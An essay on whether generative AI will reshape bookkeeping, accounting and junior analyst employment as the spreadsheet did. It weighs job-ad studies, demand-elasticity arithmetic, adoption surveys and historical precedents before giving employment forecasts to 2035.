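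The best evidence on accounting recruitment concerns an older kind of AI. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *AI and the accounting profession* describes a study of 76 million job ads that about 6,800 public companies posted between 2014 and 2023. Daniela De la Parra, John Gallemore and two colleagues looked for ads that asked for both accounting and skills such as machine learning. For each of these AI specialists a company hired, it posted about five fewer jobs requiring accounting skills, about two of them traditional roles such as auditor or tax specialist.

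The quality of the companies' accounts did not seem to decline. Those using more AI filed their annual reports about five days sooner, spent roughly $425,000 less on audits, and were no more likely to have to correct their published figures. If they had merely left their accounting departments understaffed, one would expect slower reports and more corrections.

Still, the association the researchers found may not be causal, because companies chose when to hire AI specialists. A company reorganizing its finance department might hire one, send routine work abroad and stop advertising for junior staff, all in the same year. Or a company might turn to AI because it can't find accountants. Kim and colleagues found that firms short of accountants turned to ordinary software for that reason. Job ads also don't show how many people a company hired or laid off.

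Gallemore says a company that once needed 10 or 20 junior accountants might now need two to oversee the process. That would be a cut of at least 80 percent, far larger than anything the study measured. Fewer than 3 percent of the ads in each area of accounting were for AI specialists, and the researchers call the effect on jobs relatively modest so far.

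## Which parts of the comparison with AI hold

The spreadsheet's history is a fair guide to how slowly firms reorganize and why somebody still has to sign the accounts. It is little help in predicting who will do the extra analysis that people order when analysis gets cheaper, because AI can already do some of that work and spreadsheets could not. The comparison should therefore reassure experienced accountants more than people who hope to become analysts.

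### The argument for a repeat

In *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now*, a February 2026 Wall Street Journal column, Greg Ip argues that despite plenty of fear, there is little evidence that AI is destroying jobs. Software jobs, supposedly among the most vulnerable, were at a record high.

Harford said on the BBC that technology "chisels away" the parts of a job that are easy to automate and leaves people to adapt to the rest, and he expected other white-collar jobs to change as accounting had. In *Whose job is safe from AI?*, Harford (2025) warns that automation can also make a job duller. Spreadsheets took over the most tedious part of a skilled job, but he describes a headset that tells warehouse workers which item to fetch next and so removes the little thinking their work still required.

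According to the full argument, VisiCalc took seconds to do calculations that some people did for a living, but it did only part of any job. Calculation became cheaper, so businesses ordered more analysis. People did that analysis and were paid well for it because it took judgment that not everyone had. The change took decades, so most clerks could retire or move on, and a person remained responsible for the figures. The conclusion is that AI, as another tool that makes office work cheaper, should change office jobs without eliminating them.

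The spreadsheet precedent applies to AI only if every step holds for AI too. If one fails, a better precedent may be telephone operators, whose jobs nearly all disappeared.

The historical evidence is also weaker than the argument implies. Spreadsheets probably explain less than a fifth of the shortfall in clerks, so office software as a whole is the real precedent. Some versions of the argument use impossible numbers. Fortune (2026) quotes a claim that the country lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. The claimed loss is about twice the actual fall since 1980, and there were only 443,100 financial analysts in 2025.

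Recent evidence for the optimists can be just as shaky. The Economist's *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong* points out that real wages in professional and business services have risen 5 percent since late 2022. But average pay also rises when firms hire fewer low-paid beginners. The magazine's job counts are shaky too. *Fact-checking an AI optimist article in The Economist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found every job category it checked had grown more slowly in 2022–2025 than in 2016–2019. The Economist had reported 21 percent more paralegals, while the annual averages showed 2.6 percent fewer.

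### A tool that does part of the job

The spreadsheet's limits were permanent. Lotus and Excel added charts and macros, but no version could phone a late payer or work out why a delivery note was missing, so clerks and accountants could build careers on the tasks it couldn't do.

AI can attempt nearly all the routine steps in the monthly close, but in late September 2026 the best model met only about 62 percent of the criteria in Mercor's tests of that work. Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro-worker?* (2026) quotes an argument that such unreliability makes AI better at helping experts than replacing them. A tool that works unsupervised has to be right almost every time, and nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up values. But experts can use an unreliable assistant because they can tell when to ignore it.

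That is largely true of accounting in 2026, but it protects jobs only as long as the mistakes continue. *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay in which Autor and Thompson apply their work on expertise to AI, explains why the old limits may not last. Earlier programs followed rules that a programmer had to write out. AI learns from examples, so it can learn tasks that people can do but can't explain, such as reading a scrawled check.

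Autor and Thompson also describe how, in chess and Go, teams of people and machines briefly beat both the best people and the best machines. Then the programs improved so much that a human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson suspect that customer service may be going the same way.

A job can also disappear without a machine taking over all of its tasks. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) examines the popular story that tellers kept their jobs after cash machines took over one of their tasks. In a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Oks calls this account comforting but "only the first half of the story". Banking by phone did more damage to teller jobs because customers no longer needed to visit a branch.

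The paint wholesaler could go through something similar. AI now helps its clerk match the hardware shop's payments to invoices. If the two firms' systems matched their records of each order, delivery and payment as it happened, the clerk would lose most of that work, even if AI never got better at reconciling accounts.

### Whether cheaper work brings more orders

In Fortune, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, gave much the same account as Harford. Excel made financial analysis and record-keeping so cheap that far more businesses could afford them, and the need for accountants did not fall. He links this to the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

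But the paradox is about the use of a resource, not about jobs. If AI makes analysis cheaper, businesses may well use much more computing power and do much more analysis, yet employ fewer analysts. Employment rises only if growth in demand for the work more than offsets the drop in human hours per task, and no one knows whether that happened with spreadsheets.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they predicted that over the next three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. If prices fell as much as productivity rose, a 1.4 percent price cut would increase sales by 0.8 percent, a price elasticity of demand of about 0.6.

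That estimate assumes firms pass on the whole saving. If they cut prices by only 0.7 percent, the same forecast implies an elasticity of about 1.1, and employment still falls. Employees at these firms, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

Optimists can reply that executives forecast sales only of what their firms already sell. In 1979 an accounting firm would not have predicted that a casino would use a spreadsheet to decide where to put its slot machines. Some of the demand for cheap analysis will come from firms that don't exist yet, which a survey of existing firms can't include.

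This reply works for analysts but not for bookkeeping clerks, since cheaper bookkeeping won't give the wholesaler more sales to record.

### Whether the remaining work needs experts

Computers took over routine tasks from both bookkeeping clerks and inventory clerks, but bookkeeping clerks' pay rose while inventory clerks' pay fell. Harford uses this contrast to ask whether AI will do the most skilled part of your job or the low-skilled part you have been unable to get rid of.

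AI can affect people in the same office differently, as Autor and Thompson show with the example of software engineers. AI writes the standard code and finds the simple bugs, which leaves senior engineers more time for design. But writing that code was the main thing junior engineers had to offer. Their model therefore predicts higher pay for senior engineers and lower pay for junior ones.

A senior accountant will be glad to let software write the first draft of the accruals. But that drafting may be most of a trainee's work, and trainees learn to judge estimates by making a lot of them. The same software could make the senior accountant more valuable and the trainee unnecessary.

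In Autor and Thompson's model, it is also true that when a job becomes easier, more people can do it and employment may rise. Young workers have not benefited in this way so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations has been shrinking by more than 4 percent a year. Older people may be taking the easier jobs, or AI may be doing so much of the work that employers don't hire beginners.

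Firms can't all rely on others to train their future experts. Autor and Thompson expect new arrangements to fill the gap, citing medical residencies, apprenticeships and flight simulators as models. Accounting could copy these, for example by having trainees close the books of an invented company with planted errors, much as AI models now do in tests. But someone would have to pay for the training, and a firm that trains people may lose them to one that doesn't.

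Accounting also has a precedent much older than the spreadsheet. Sangster (2026), in *A Profession at a Crossroads*, compares accountants with the bookkeepers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For about six hundred years, merchants had kept a separate account for each venture, such as a voyage, to see what it earned. Then industrialization, new company laws between 1844 and 1868, and shareholders who wanted to know a company's income changed what accounts were for. Chartered accountants took charge of the new work, and bookkeepers became their assistants.

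In this comparison, today's accountants are in the bookkeepers' position and risk having others decide what their job becomes. Sangster gives the example of PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, recruiting AI engineers instead of accounting graduates. He thinks accountants have an advantage over the bookkeepers because they already have professional bodies that could lead the change. He also warns that in the earlier change, the new accounts lost the detailed cost information that the old ones contained, and it took until well into the twentieth century to make up for it.

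Sangster is right that an occupation can lose control of its work without a machine doing all of it. But his evidence of a crisis today is only weakly relevant to AI. He cites a 56 percent fall in accounting enrollments since 2010 and the departure of 300,000 American accountants between 2019 and 2022, nearly all of which happened before ChatGPT. Bookkeepers' lower status also did not mean fewer jobs, since clerical employment in the United States grew about fiftyfold between 1870 and 1930. Professional bodies can protect their existing members at the expense of newcomers, for example by defending the right to sign accounts while firms stop hiring trainees.

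### Who does the additional work

After electronic spreadsheets arrived in 1979, the software did the arithmetic, but for each additional scenario a person still had to decide what to change, build the formulas and explain the answer. An AI system can attempt all of these steps, though in June 2026 the best one tested got only about a third of large financial models completely right.

The difference matters a great deal for employment. Suppose, as before, that spreadsheets cut the hours per analysis to a fifth, the price falls equally far and the elasticity is 1.5. Orders rise so much that total hours reach 2.24 times their original level. AI then takes over 60 percent of those hours. If the price stays the same, so do orders, and people work

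2.24 × 0.4 = 0.89

times as many hours as before the spreadsheet. The entire gain is gone, even though nobody orders less analysis than before.

The price might stay the same because the seller keeps the saving, or because AI subscriptions and extra checking use it up. If it falls to *p* times its previous level and the elasticity is now *E*, hours are 2.24 × 0.4 × *p*^(−*E*). The table shows total human hours, with the level before spreadsheets as 1:

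| Price after AI | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 20% lower | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 60% lower | 1.41 | 3.54 |

Hours end up above 2.24 only when demand is still elastic and buyers get the whole saving. In the other cases, AI reduces human work.

With an elasticity of 1.5 and a price that falls in line with human hours, the formula gives 3.2 times as much human work as before AI when AI does 90 percent of each analysis, and ten times as much when it does 99 percent. When AI does everything, human work falls to zero. Demand would level off long before human work grew tenfold, but employment can still grow for years under partial automation and then collapse when AI takes over the last human task.

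Something similar happened to British weavers. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, recounts how the spinning jenny made yarn cheap in the 1760s. More people bought cloth, so employers needed more weavers and paid them better. Later the power loom mechanized weaving too, and handloom weavers ended up working 18-hour days for collapsing wages. After VisiCalc, accountants and analysts may have been in the position weavers were in after the spinning jenny, because cheap calculation increased demand for their part of the work. Ip's claim that technology has never caused a job apocalypse can still be true, because the economy as a whole found other work for people, though that did little to help the weavers.

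The best reply is that people will take on tasks that don't exist yet. Autor and Thompson point out that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that had not been invented in 1940. Someone will have to decide which problems AI should work on and whether its answers suit a particular business. But Autor and Thompson warn that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different people from those who lost out, and that the new work may not come fast enough.

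Their essay describes two possible futures. In one, new jobs appear that nobody can picture today, as happened after farming declined. In the other, machines do everything better and more cheaply, and human work has no market value. They don't say which is more likely. They are highly confident that most adults will still have fairly familiar jobs in 2030, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

### How fast offices change

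Individuals have taken up AI much faster than they took up computers. Early in 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT came out, 43 percent of American workers said they used AI on the job, according to St. Louis Fed figures in TechInformed. Judging by the surveys of 1989 and 1993, computer use at work reached the same level in about 1992, twelve years after VisiCalc. AI also spread faster than the internet, which took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two (Anthropic, 2025).

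One reason is that AI runs on computers that offices already own, whereas a spreadsheet user in 1984 had to spend about $3,000 on one. Adoption is even higher in professional, scientific and technical services, the industry group that includes accounting firms. In that group, 69.5 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, up from 52.4 percent a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026).

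Most of this use is light. TechInformed reports that workers spent 5.2 percent of all work hours using AI, or about five hours a week for each user. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which tasks they used AI for. In 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks were done with AI by at least half of the people who do them, according to a summary from the St. Louis Fed. Some people used AI for far more tasks than others doing similar work, so an occupation's exposure score explains only about half of the variation in use.

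Businesses are further behind in using AI, especially small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charts the Census Bureau's survey up to October 2026. About 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 24 percent of those with 20 to 49. Few firms had changed their staffing because of it. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest saw no change. These percentages count every firm equally, however many jobs it added or cut, so they don't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment.

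The history of computers suggests that AI's larger effects will take longer. Lichtenberg describes research by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs on how computers affected productivity in different industries. Computers slightly held back productivity for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked in the twelfth. If ChatGPT's release corresponds to that of the IBM PC in 1981, the gains from AI would become visible around 2030 and peak around 2034. Peng found that the main obstacle was reorganization. Firms had to spend at least $1.70 on software, data and new ways of working for each dollar of hardware, and they now seem to be reorganizing more slowly than they did in the 1990s.

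Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a similar view of AI in general in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on the technology. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

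The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a very different view on the same day in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate from the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and on METR's guess that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this was less than 4 percent. So progress is faster than they thought, but the failed forecast is also a reason to be cautious about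 their models, and they admit they haven't worked out why it failed.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Even if a system could do all office work in 2027, it would not be running the paint wholesaler's accounts that year, because the business's owner would first have to hear of it, trust it and connect it to the bank. Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case on that point. But the history of computers may be a poor guide to how long such steps will take. Unlike a spreadsheet, a sufficiently capable AI could help a firm reorganize by moving the old records, writing the new procedures and answering the staff's questions.

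A faster change would not necessarily force many clerks out. If the decline in clerks between 1980 and 2018 had taken ten years, their number would have fallen by just under 4 percent a year; if it had taken five, by about 7 percent. Roughly 10 percent of clerks leave each year anyway, so in both cases the loss would still fall mainly on people looking for a first job.

### Who answers for mistakes

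The spreadsheet made it easy for people without training to produce official-looking figures. According to a Financial Times essay quoted in ArnoldIT's *Is AI Another VisiCalc Moment?* (2024), such people endlessly misuse spreadsheets, without the error checks that accountants had developed over centuries. The essay calls the parallel with generative AI "alarmingly on the nose". An introduction to Davies's essay on Excel uses the term "Excel-slop" for undocumented workbooks whose makers didn't expect to be held accountable for them.

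People kept some of the work because executives and auditors still have to take responsibility for public companies' reports by signing them. This part of the comparison carries over best to AI because it depends on law, not on what the software can do. As long as AI gives different answers to the same question, a careful signer also has a reason to pay people to check them.

But only one person has to sign. Suppose the wholesaler's accountant spends ten hours on the monthly close, one of them on the final review. The legal duty protects only that hour. If AI ever makes fewer mistakes than the staff do, the signatory will have less reason to employ people to check its work. A software company could also offer to pay for its product's errors, which would satisfy many owners of small firms, since nobody requires them to have an audit.

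People also don't always check the spreadsheets they are responsible for. In the audit of 25 working files, most developers had done no formal testing. Managers may likewise come to accept AI's work without checking it, because it usually looks right and they have no time.

### Forecasts for clerks, accountants and junior analysts

These forecasts assume that AI able to do all white-collar work will not be in ordinary office use by 2030. If it is, the number of accountants will depend mainly on how many the law requires, and past employment trends will be of little use in predicting it.

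Two measures can help predict how quickly bookkeeping clerk jobs will decline. One is the share of month-end tasks that an AI system gets completely right in all eight attempts, which was below 3 percent for every model in July 2026. The other is the share of firms with 20 to 49 employees that use AI, which is now 24 percent. If both pass 50 percent by the end of 2028, clerk jobs will probably fall by about 5 percent a year from then on, close to the rate at which clerical work has recently declined relative to other jobs. That would leave about 1.05 million jobs in 2035, compared with 1.53 million in 2025. If either share stays well below 50 percent, the 2035 total is more likely to be between 1.17 million and 1.45 million. The lower figure continues the 2000 to 2019 decline in full-time clerks, and the higher figure is the official projection. Test scores have been rising fast, so slow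 adoption by small firms is more likely to delay the change than AI's performance.

The number of accountants needed will depend partly on what happens to fees as the hours per client fall. Suppose AI saves a fifth of accountants' hours by 2030. If fees fall by about as much, the elasticity of demand is close to 1 and the law still requires people to sign, there should still be roughly 1.6 million accountants. If fees keep up with inflation and clients order no more work than before, about 1.3 million accountants could do all the work. Audit fees and billing records would show the difference before job counts did. Pay would help to explain a fall in the number of accountants. If the cause were a shortage of accountants, their pay should grow faster than the national median, which it did not do between 2024 and 2025.

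Junior analysts face the greatest risk, even if the total number of analysts grows. If a senior analyst used to need four juniors to build and update financial models, and with AI needs two, firms would have to do twice as much analysis to hire as many juniors as before. If AI gets at least 90 percent of large financial models completely right, up from about a third in June 2026, and managers start running their own scenarios, entry-level hiring could halve within three years. If the models still need hours of checking, firms will have more reason to keep hiring juniors to check them. Official counts don't separate junior analysts from senior ones, so the first signs would probably appear in job ads that ask for little or no experience.
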